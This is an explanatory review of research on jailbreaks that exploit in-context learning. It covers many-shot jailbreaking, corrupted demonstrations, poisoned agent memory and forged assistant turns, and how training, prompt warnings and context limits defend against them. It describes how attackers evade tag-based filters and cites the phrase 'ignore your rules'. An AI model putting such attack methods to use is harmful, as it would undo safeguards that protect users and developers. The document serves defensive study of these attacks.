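# Defences against adversarial prompts that exploit in-context learning

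## In-context learning and how an attacker can use it

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to learn a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word piece, or "token". If a prompt contains the lines "house – maison", "bread – pain" and "dog –", the most likely continuation is "chien". The model infers the task from the two word pairs, although the prompt doesn't mention French or ask for a translation. If the pairs were countries and their capitals, the same model would supply a capital instead.

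Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave in-context learning its standard description in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Each example in a prompt is a demonstration, or shot. In their terms, a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, which for GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Across the paper's tests, larger models tended to gain more from demonstrations.

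In symbols, a model that has seen K demonstrations, each a question x with its answer y, draws its answer to a new question x from

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x).

An attacker who cannot touch the weights can still change what stands to the right of the bar.

### Role tags and safety training

In a chat product, the application sends the model a list of messages, with role tags that mark which text comes from the system, the user or the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, adds a developer role for whoever builds an application on the model and a tool role for the output of programs such as web browsers. It ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and it gives tool output and the assistant's own earlier messages no authority to instruct the model.

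After its initial training on general text, a model goes through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with such requests anyway. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), this kind of training also teaches a model that system text is authoritative, that user and tool text may contain anything, and that assistant text usually shows the model itself behaving as it should. An attacker can exploit that last expectation by filling a prompt with invented assistant turns that answer dangerous questions.

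Such a forgery can influence a model even though the *Model Spec* gives assistant messages no authority and tells the model not to let lower-ranking content, including its own previous messages, affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. The ranking applies to instructions, but a demonstration gives no instruction and only makes one continuation more probable than another. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also concedes that the company's models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*, partly because no training process can cover every behaviour.

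Tags also separate speakers less firmly than they appear to. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to read from a model's internal state which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They then put text written in the style of a user inside tool tags. In three of the models, the classifiers gave that text a 79% to 88% chance of being a user's, though the chance should have been almost zero if tags alone determined the role.

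### Three positions for an attacker

An attacker who writes the whole user message wants an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the best-known case, the attacker fills the prompt with many demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, assume an attacker who cannot see the model's weights or internal state and works only through conversation, adapting along the way. How easily an attacker can forge assistant turns depends on the product. OpenAI lets developers who use its programming interface (API) send "assistant" messages that no model generated. Anil, Durmus and colleagues noted in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not support this, so an attacker using an ordinary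 chat window has to write the fake dialogue as plain text inside one message.

The defender controls everything except what the attacker writes. A company that owns the model can retrain it or modify its internal activations. Anyone who runs an application can add text to the prompt before the model reads it and use classifiers to judge whether prompts or answers are harmful. Researchers disagree about how much of the attacker's text a defender may alter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues allow only additions, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery let the host remove role tags that a user has typed.

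An attacker can alter or plant some of the examples in a developer's prompt. Suppose a company uses a prompt with eight labelled examples to sort customer messages by topic. An attacker with access to the examples could try to make the system give wrong answers, harming the company and its customers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* that small changes to the letters and words of the examples can do this, even when the labels and the customer's message stay the same. Because developers reuse the same examples for many inputs, one corrupted set can cause wrong answers to messages the attacker never sees.

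Safety training offers little help, because the customer hasn't asked for anything a model should refuse. The defender's advantage is that the examples belong to the developer, who can keep a trusted copy, check it, swap suspicious demonstrations for others or add clean ones. Defenders can also retrain the model and check its answers, though a check for harmful content won't catch a wrong topic label.

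**Placing text in a store from which a system retrieves examples.** Many applications keep a large store of examples and, for each new question, fetch the entries that resemble it most. They do this because the choice of examples affects the quality of the answers. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) notes that results can range from almost random to comparable with the best systems, depending on which examples the retriever picks. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often keep a similar store of records from earlier work, called memory.

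An attacker who plants records in an agent's memory wants to steer someone else's later session, and needs the retriever to select those records then. *MIND* (2026), a study of one defence for agents, distinguishes direct injection, by someone with limited write access to the memory store, from indirect injection, by an ordinary user whose conversations the agent saves. Where users share one memory, the indirect route makes every user a potential attacker, as *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) demonstrated.

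The defender in *MIND* suspects that the store may contain poisoned records but does not know which ones they are, what triggers them or what the attacker wants. This defender can filter records retrieved from the store and guard what is written to it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* also recommends separate memories and strong user authentication, which act at the source. An operator who controls the prompt or the weights can change those too, but these changes take effect only after the bad record has reached the model.

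### How these attacks differ from other jailbreaks

In all three positions, the model infers a pattern from examples that the attacker has tampered with. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats the manipulation of in-context learning as a separate category. Two other kinds of attack need no demonstrations. A role-play jailbreak places the request inside a fiction and asks the model to stay in character. An optimised string is a run of characters that a search program has found to make compliance more likely, often by using the model's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes in-context attacks as leading a model to imitate unsafe behaviour by completing a pattern, without any explicit violation of instructions.

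A filter that looks for gibberish or for phrases such as "ignore your rules" will miss a many-shot jailbreak made up of a hundred fluent questions and answers. A classifier that detects harmful subject matter has a better chance of catching it, but hardly any chance of catching an attack that changes two letters of a film review used as a demonstration.

Hiding instructions in documents, usually called prompt injection, is more closely related. The attacker puts a command into a web page or an email, and the attack succeeds if a model that was only supposed to read the text obeys it. Poisoned examples may reach the model by the same route, but they demonstrate a behaviour instead of commanding it. Some real attacks combine the two. The poisoned records in *MIND*'s illustration, for example, are stored in memory like examples of past work but contain orders to give the opposite of the retrieved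 answer.

Ye and colleagues instead count forged assistant turns as a form of prompt injection, because the text gains authority from a role it does not have. Both descriptions may fit the same prompt, but they lead to different defences. If the forged turns work because they pass for the model's own words, a defender should make the assistant harder to imitate. But if they work because any consistent run of examples shifts the model's predictions, that protection will not be enough.

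### Why developers cannot simply switch the ability off

Few people would want to solve the problem by making a model ignore the examples in its prompt, because in-context learning is so useful. Before GPT-3, as Brown and colleagues point out, good performance on a new task typically required further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning replaced that with a few lines that anyone can type, and people now rely on it whenever they paste in two old reports and ask for a third in the same format.

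A milder remedy is to shorten the context window. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) calls this the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but rejects it because users would lose the benefit of long inputs. It also wouldn't stop attackers in the other two positions, since a handful of corrupted demonstrations fits into any window. Even an attacker who writes the whole message doesn't always need a long one. In one setting of *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, four harmful demonstrations raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from about 16% to 34%.

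That leaves selective protection, which stops the model from learning harmful patterns but lets it learn the rest. The central difficulty of the field is whether this can be done without loss. Anil and colleagues found that performance on harmless tasks improves with the number of demonstrations along the same kind of curve as the success of their attack. They cautiously inferred that if the same internal mechanism drives both, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging harmless learning. This is a reasonable conjecture, but two curves of the same shape do not prove a shared mechanism.

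Attacks are also harder to detect because the examples alone often don't show whether a prompt is harmful. A team that moderates an online forum may give a model fifty hateful messages, each correctly labelled, so that it learns to detect others. A crude defence could mistake that prompt for an attack.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge is usually another model; Chen, Zhang and colleagues use LlamaGuard-3, a classifier built for the purpose. Judges can disagree badly. Ackerman and Panickssery used two models to assess the same answers to prompts that demonstrated insulting the user. One rated 27% of the answers appropriate and the other 46%, which puts the attack success rate at 73% or 54%.

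The meaning of "attack success rate" also depends on the attacker's position. Wang and colleagues, who study corrupted demonstrations, define it as the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong. In one of their tests, Vicuna-7B classified 41.4% of texts correctly with clean demonstrations and 1.6% with corrupted ones, an attack success rate of 96%. That rate doesn't reflect the fact that the model was wrong more often than not before the attack.

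A low attack success rate also reflects only the attacks that someone tried. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, almost always succeeded against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable a model finds a given answer. For a harmful answer a\* to a final question q\*, after n demonstrations, it is

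NLL = −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, q_n, a_n, q\*),

averaged over many choices of demonstrations and questions. Lower means more probable, so an attacker wants it low. Its merit is that it registers changes which counting cannot. Suppose that extra demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. A researcher who samples a hundred answers will most likely see no harmful one in either case and report 0% twice, while the negative log-likelihood falls from 9.2 to 6.9.

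However, this measure tracks only one particular wording, and a model may assign that wording a low probability while giving an equally harmful answer in other words. The measure also doesn't capture the effect of defences outside the model, since a classifier that blocks the answer doesn't change the model's probabilities. Finally, it requires access to those probabilities, which not every company provides, so Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison.

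The other two measures record how much a defence harms a model's normal performance. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and researchers test for it with questions that sound dangerous but are not. Ackerman and Panickssery took 200 of these from a collection called OR-Bench, along with 200 requests that a model should refuse, so that a model could not do well by answering everything. Researchers can learn little from such tests about long prompts full of harmless demonstrations, where a defence against many-shot jailbreaking seems most likely to misfire. The tests also miss answers that get worse without becoming refusals, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues add general tests of mathematics, knowledge and the handling of long documents.

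Retained in-context learning is how well a defended model still learns from harmless examples. Ackerman and Panickssery measure it with a task that has no instructions. The model sees between 1 and 64 strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "odd" and "even", and has to continue the pattern. Success depends entirely on the demonstrations, so the test isolates in-context learning. But the task has nothing to do with harmful subjects, so a defence could pass it and still ruin the forum moderators' prompt.

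## Anthropic's 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking and its first defences

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024, and Anil and colleagues presented the full paper later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Other researchers had already shown that a few demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests could weaken a model's refusals. During 2023, the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to a million or more, and the new study examined what an attacker could do with the extra space.

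### Models, behaviours and success rates

Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. They compared all five on yes-or-no questions that test for malevolent traits such as psychopathy, and ran most of the other experiments on Claude 2.0 alone. Another test used harmful requests from four categories that AI companies' usage policies forbid. A third used 568 ordinary questions, on topics such as Cantonese opera and buying a guitar, which a jailbroken model answers with abuse.

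The researchers used in-context learning to judge the answers to harmful requests, giving Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and asking it to recognise refusals. It was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 hand-labelled answers.

The attack success rates on Claude 2.0 for the four categories of harmful request were:

| Demonstrations | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
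|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The longest of these prompts came to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate had not levelled off. Other behaviours needed fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 demonstrations brought all five models close to a 100% rate of harmful answers.

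A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful behaviours. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the 200 behaviours tested. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded 2% of the time.

Anil and colleagues found that looking for demonstrations on the same subject as the final request would not be enough to catch the attack. Demonstrations only about discrimination did not elicit deceptive answers, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. For most of the other categories, leaving out the target subject weakened the attack, though success still rose with the number of demonstrations.

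### The power law

Besides success rates, the researchers measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers, and found that it followed a simple curve:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations. C sets the height of the curve and equals the NLL after one demonstration if K is zero. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls, since each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, a long enough prompt can push the probability of the harmful answer as close to 1 as the attacker likes, but a positive K caps the typical probability at about e^(−K).

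Taking logarithms with K = 0 gives a straight line:

log NLL = log C − α·log n

This is why researchers speak of an intercept, log C, and a slope, α. The line slopes downwards, and a larger α means a steeper fall. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how readily the model misbehaves with no demonstrations, although the formula has no finite value at n = 0. In an appendix they propose a variant, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which does have a finite value there and flattens out for short prompts. The extra constant n_c marks roughly where the flat part ends.

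An invented example shows why the distinction matters to a defender. Suppose that K = 0 and that a model fails once its NLL drops to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. Setting C·n^(−α) equal to 1 gives the number of demonstrations an attacker needs:

n = C^(1/α)

A model with C = 4 and α = 0.5 fails at 4² = 16 demonstrations. One defence doubles C, so the model fails at 8² = 64. Another keeps C at 4 and halves α, so the model fails at 4⁴ = 256. The last row of the table shows a defence that raises the floor instead.

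| Invented model | NLL at n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | Fails at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 64 |
| C = 4, α = 0.25, K = 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 256 |
| C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | never |

At this slope, doubling C always quadruples the length of the prompt an attacker needs. Halving α squares the number of demonstrations needed, so it helps more when the original model is already harder to jailbreak. If the original model failed at 100 demonstrations, doubling C would raise that number to 400 and halving α would raise it to 10,000. A long enough prompt would still succeed after α is halved. To protect a model at every prompt length, a defence has to bring α close to zero while the NLL is still above the threshold, or raise K above the threshold.

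Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks began at an NLL of around 1.0 on one of their datasets, but no single threshold applies to every dataset. Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over every token of an answer, so it can exceed 100 for a paragraph of abuse and fall far below 1 for a "yes" or "no". Their curves are best compared within a dataset, before and after some change.

A company could watch for long runs of user and assistant turns inside a single message, so one such comparison tested whether the attack still worked without the usual role tags. The researchers relabelled the speakers in several ways. The intercept shifted but the slope hardly changed, and the relabelled prompts were, if anything, more effective. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed that over the first few exchanges it came to represent unfamiliar labels much as it represents the real ones.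 An attacker could therefore evade a filter that recognises only the standard tags without making the attack much less effective.

### Why a power law, and what model size does to it

Harmless tasks follow curves of the same kind, as noted above, which led Anil and colleagues to look for a general cause. They worked out a toy model in which a single attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier text, reads a summary v_i from each demonstration and passes on the average:

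h_n = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n)/n

As demonstrations accumulate, this average settles towards a fixed value, and the variance of its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the rest of the network responds smoothly to h_n, the gap between the expected success rate and its limit also shrinks as 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The toy model shows how such a curve can arise from averaging, but it can't account for exponents that vary from one model to another, and the researchers left testing it to future work. They also cite a theoretical argument that a long enough prompt can lead a model into any behaviour it is capable of, if the model updates on its prompt as a Bayesian reasoner would.

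In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes on the insult test and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of misbehaving. Anil and colleagues found this worrying because larger models could also do the most harm. Their appendix gives mixed results for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. A formula in which size affects only the height of the curve, not its slope, fitted the results on school mathematics and on questions that invite common misconceptions, but not those on the psychopathy questions. The evidence that larger models have steeper slopes therefore comes from some tasks in one company's models.

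Later models have resisted the attack better. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 with 256 demonstrations. Both are well below Claude 2.0's rate with 205 demonstrations, although the test questions differed. The rates for the two later models still rose as the prompts grew longer.

### What training did to the curve

The obvious remedy is more safety training, and Anil and colleagues began with the ordinary kind. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody has chosen as good. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that a scoring model prefers. The researchers measured the curve for insults at several points during both kinds of training, and the curve for deception during reinforcement learning. The intercept went up, which means that harmful answers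 without demonstrations became less likely, but the slope did not come down. (One caption in the paper has the intercept decreasing; the main text has it rising, and only a rise fits the lower probability of harm.)

A higher NLL doesn't always mean a safer model. Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probability on fewer wordings, which makes text from any other source less probable, whether or not it is harmful. To test whether this explained the higher intercept, the researchers spread Claude 2.0's probabilities out again by adjusting its temperature, which controls how evenly a model distributes probability. The intercept dropped a little, but far less than it had risen during training, so this effect could not explain most of the rise.

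Anthropic's researchers then trained the model to resist the attack. Their supervised dataset included every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, but the target reply was always harmless. The training prompts contained 1 to 10 demonstrations, and the test prompts contained up to 30. Over about a billion tokens of training, the intercept rose again, while the slope stayed largely the same.

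With harmless demonstrations, the curve flattened almost completely, because the trained model already gave harmless answers and more examples added nothing. Harmful demonstrations still raised the probability of harmful answers much as before. The training had changed the model's default behaviour but not its ability to pick up a harmful pattern from the prompt.

Reinforcement learning against the attack also raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged. The researchers started with a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 demonstrations, so that the scoring model would penalise any harmful answer the attacks drew out. Using such attacks for up to half of all training prompts made no qualitative difference. The floor K did not change significantly under any of these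 methods either.

In the invented example, all this training moved the model from the first row of the table towards the second. This shift is the basis for the conclusion that training delays the attack but doesn't prevent it at every length. Anil and colleagues concede that a delay might be enough for a product with a limited context window. Raising the intercept, log C, by one unit multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by e^(1/α), or about seven when α is 0.5, and a large enough multiple won't fit in the window. But by the same arithmetic, an attacker who can lower the intercept needs fewer demonstrations. When the researchers combined many-shot prompts with another known jailbreak, the chance of a harmful answer increased at every length they tried.

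The conclusion about every prompt length is an extrapolation. In the supervised experiment, the researchers tested prompts with at most 30 demonstrations on a model trained with at most 10. They did not train any model on prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, the range where the attack on Claude 2.0 worked best. They said that qualitatively different fine-tuning might succeed, and Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope by fine-tuning a model.

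### Warnings added to the prompt

Adding a few sentences of text to the prompt was a better defence than any of the training. Anil and colleagues compared two defences that do not change the model's weights, attacking Claude 2.0 on 256 harmful questions with prompts of 8 to 205 demonstrations. In-Context Defense, an earlier proposal, puts examples of refusals before the user's prompt. With 20 refusals, it reduced the success rate of the 205-shot attack only from 61% to 54%. The researchers thought more refusals might help, but considered it impractical to scale a defence to the length of each attack.

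Anthropic's own Cautionary Warning Defense cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. It adds a paragraph before the user's text and a one-line reminder after it. The paragraph tells the model that the question may be a trick or may be harmless, that it should weigh the intent, and that it is free to refuse. The success rate stayed low at every prompt length tested.

The paper is inconsistent about which questions these figures cover. The main text gives them for deception only, while the appendix describes a sample from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is close to the 59% average of the four categories at 205 demonstrations in the main results, and well below the 73% for deception.

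It is also hard to tell why the warning worked so much better than the refusals. The refusals came only at the start, hundreds of turns before the final question, whereas the warning had text both before and after the whole prompt. Position can matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues found that a 32-shot attack succeeded 58% of the time with a safety demonstration at the start, but only 4.2% of the time with the same demonstration at the end. Part of the warning's advantage may therefore come from its last line, which nobody tested separately.

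Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested a very similar defence in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, wrapping each user message in two reminders that ChatGPT should act responsibly. Their 580 test prompts paired 58 jailbreaks from the internet with 10 harmful tasks, and nearly all the jailbreaks asked the model to play a character without rules. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT and from 20% to under 5% on GPT-4. It fell only from 87% to 70% on Vicuna, an open model whose developers had put little emphasis on safety training. Reminders seem to strengthen values that the model has already learned in training, so they help less where those values are missing.

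In that study, using both halves of the reminder worked better than using either alone, and a reminder at the front worked better than one at the back. Chen and colleagues observed a different pattern, but a short role-play prompt leaves little distance between the front and the final request.

Xie and colleagues also ran some of the tests that have not yet been run on the cautionary warning. On a dozen ordinary language tasks, ChatGPT performed about as well with the reminder as without it. Accuracy fell most in judging whether one sentence follows from another, from 72.9% to 69.0%, apparently because the model became more cautious and chose "neutral" more often. Two adaptive attacks that told the model to disregard the surrounding instructions did not generally defeat the defence.

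The reminder was less effective against forged dialogue. In a separate test, where the attacker tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses, it reduced the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak from 63% to 21% for one set of addresses. When the attacker also wrote a fake reply in which ChatGPT agreed to cooperate, the rate fell only from 93% to 80%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the fake agreement weakened the reminder. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on fake replies throughout, so this result is a reason for caution about the 2% figure. That figure also comes from only one model, and Anil and colleagues did not test the warning against an attacker who knew its wording. Nor did they check whether the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests, though they called for work on that trade-off.

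### What Anthropic deployed

Anthropic said in April 2024 that it had already deployed some mitigations and was working on others. Anil and colleagues reported most success with methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it, and said one such method had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. They did not specify which of these methods Anthropic's products used, what the classifier looked for or how often it flagged harmless prompts. The company was still studying how the methods affected the usefulness of its models, including the then-new Claude 3 family, and expected attackers to try variations to evade detection.

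### Limiting the length of the prompt

Shortening the context window would be a defence that needs no classifier or training. The harmful-request prompts averaged about 340 tokens per demonstration, so a 4,000-token window would have held about 11. With 8 demonstrations, the attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded at most about 1% of the time, and with 16 it succeeded 6% of the time in the worst category. Returning to the window sizes of early 2023 would have removed most of the danger for requests of this kind. A million-token window can hold nearly 3,000 such demonstrations, more than ten times as many as the researchers tried.

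Limiting context length is a less effective defence when the demonstrations are short. Claude 2.0 insulted users in most of its answers after about 8 examples, many only a sentence or two long. Llama 2's context window was just 4,096 tokens, but it fitted enough yes-or-no demonstrations to produce malevolent answers almost every time. To stop these attacks as well, a company would have to set the limit below the context length that many chatbots offered before long windows existed.

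Limiting the context window would prevent users from doing tasks that need long prompts, such as asking about a whole novel or codebase, and from improving a model's answers with hundreds of harmless examples. A limit makes more sense in combination with training. If training raises the number of demonstrations the attack needs to 64 and the window holds only 50, the attack fails. The protection lasts only until the company lengthens the window, which it may regard as a routine improvement. Anil and colleagues drew a similar lesson and urged developers, before release, to have one team look for new attacks and another assess the safety of seemingly minor updates.

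### Why the researchers published the attack

Anthropic confidentially briefed other AI developers and academic researchers before announcing the attack. Anil and colleagues gave four reasons for going public. They had found the attack difficult to fix and hoped that wider attention would speed up a solution. They also wanted to encourage AI companies to share such discoveries openly. Since the method was simple and shorter versions had already been published, they thought others would soon find it anyway. They also judged that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to deal with jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

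The researchers also argued that few people were yet using language models in high-stakes settings such as defence or health care, and that policymakers would need to know if the attack could not be fully fixed. The likelihood of rediscovery is the strongest of these arguments, because secrecy would have given defenders little extra time. Publication allowed other groups to start on defences, but they had to rebuild the experiments because Anthropic kept its code, data and models private. The judgement about catastrophic risk applied only to the models of early 2024, and the researchers expected that it might not hold for later ones.

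## Two mathematical accounts of why examples can outweigh safety training

Anthropic's power law describes how fast a harmful answer becomes more probable as demonstrations accumulate, but it doesn't explain why safety training shifts the curve without flattening it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes a statistical explanation, in which a model treats the examples in its prompt as evidence about which task it is doing, and safety training makes the harmful task less probable at the start. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) had already used a similar explanation to prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can always undo safety training.

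### Examples as evidence about the task

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible explanation of what it sees, and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. Here the explanations are tasks. Suppose there are only two possible tasks, playing an assistant that complies with harmful requests and playing one that refuses them. Safety training has made the first very improbable. But each demonstration of compliance is more likely to come from the complying assistant than from the refusing one, so it moves some probability towards the harmful task.

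Arora and colleagues write ρ for the prior probability of a task and P for the probability that the task gives to one example. After n examples, the weight of a task is proportional to ρ·Pⁿ, and the learner predicts the next answer by averaging the tasks' predictions according to these weights. With h for the harmful task and s for the safe one, the probability of another harmful answer is

p(n) = (ρ_h·P_h^(Kn+1) + ρ_s·P_s^(Kn+1)) / (ρ_h·P_h^(Kn) + ρ_s·P_s^(Kn))

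K is the learning efficiency and is unrelated to the floor K in the power law. Without it, each demonstration would count as one update, even though demonstrations contain many tokens and some are more informative than others. If K is 0.1, ten demonstrations count as one update. The formula treats all demonstrations as identical, so it describes an average prompt rather than any particular attack.

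Dividing the weight of the harmful task by the weight of the safe one gives a simpler expression:

odds after n examples = prior odds × (P_h/P_s)^(Kn)

If the ratio is 2 and K = 1, every example doubles the odds. The table shows how probable the harmful task becomes from two starting points.

| Examples | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
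| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |

The harmful task reaches even odds after about 10 examples in one case and about 20 in the other. A developer who makes it a thousand times less probable therefore gains only ten examples. In general, the number of examples an attacker needs for even odds is

n = ln(1/prior odds) / (K·ln(P_h/P_s))

The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the prior, so lowering the prior has little effect. Halving K doubles the number needed, whatever the prior, as does reducing the ratio from 2 to about 1.4. If the ratio is 1, the examples provide no evidence either way, so the odds do not change.

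As n grows, p(n) rises towards a ceiling of P_h, the probability of a harmful answer once the model has settled on the harmful task. If training made P_h very small, a long prompt would help the attacker little. It therefore matters whether safety training changes only the prior or also the other parameters.

### Small models with a known prior

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on models whose training data they had made themselves. They generated equal amounts of text from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that each produce symbols in a characteristic pattern. They then trained small GPT-2-style models on this text, the largest with 16 layers and 114 million parameters. Each process stands for a task, and all five tasks have the same true prior because each supplied the same amount of text. When the researchers fitted the law, they recovered priors that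 were noisy but roughly equal, and K was higher when the examples were longer.

They compared the Bayesian law with Anthropic's two power-law formulas and an S-shaped logistic curve. When fitted to all the data, all four had errors between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average probability. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 4.9% against 6.2% for the ordinary power law. When they used the first 10% or more, it lost that advantage in models with eight or more layers.

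The next experiments imitated safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on text from one favoured process and treated the other four as behaviour to suppress. After a certain amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process, and larger models needed more training to reach this point. Light training mainly changed the prior, but heavier training also lowered the probabilities that the models gave to typical text from the suppressed processes, so it damaged their knowledge of those processes.

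Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one text in a pair over the other, also affected more than the prior. It even lowered the probability of typical text from the favoured process. After the heaviest training of either kind, the errors of all four curves rose to about 10% or more, so the fitted parameters are least reliable for the models that changed most.

### Llama and Gemma models

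Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests included two sets of reasoning questions, three sets of yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and harmful requests from HarmBench. For the harmful requests, they measured the probability that the model would begin its answer with a fixed phrase typical of compliance, rather than judging the whole answer.

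On average, the logistic curve had an error of 16.0%, the Bayesian law 16.3%, and the two power laws 16.4% and 16.8%. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The errors varied widely between datasets. The Bayesian law's error never exceeded 11% on the personality questions. It was least accurate on the harmful requests, which most resembled a real jailbreak. Its error there ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for Gemma 2B, meaning that Gemma's typical error was larger than the average probability itself.

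The most direct evidence of what safety training changes comes from comparing Llama 3.1 8B Base, which was trained only on general text, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also had instruction tuning. Instruct had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but the unsafe task still came to dominate with enough demonstrations. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior and leaves the model's knowledge of the task intact.

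Their own fitted values are less tidy. The last two columns of the table give the probability of a typical answer once the model has converged on the task. Ranges cover both the trait and its opposite.

| Dataset | K, Base | K, Instruct | Probability, Base | Probability, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
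| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

If instruction tuning had changed only the prior, the two versions would have matching values in this table. Instead, learning efficiency fell by more than half on the personality questions and more than doubled on the harmful requests. A lower K does not prove that the model learns more slowly, because a larger gap between P_h and P_s can compensate. The fall from 0.85 to 0.39 is stronger evidence of a real change, because it lowers the maximum success rate of a long prompt. But it applies to only one opening phrase, and Instruct may comply in other words.

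At the fitted efficiencies, the ten extra examples become many more. With a ratio of 2 and Instruct's K of 0.035 on harmful requests, the odds double only about every 29 examples, so an attacker needs about 285 extra examples to overcome a thousandfold suppression. That could matter in a product with a short context window, though the number of extra examples still grows only logarithmically with the suppression.

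Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with language models being Bayesian learners but do not prove it, because non-Bayesian curves fit equally well. The same reservation applies to their remark that Anthropic's toy model of averaging must be wrong because curves that level off at both ends fit better, since the difference in average error was under one percentage point.

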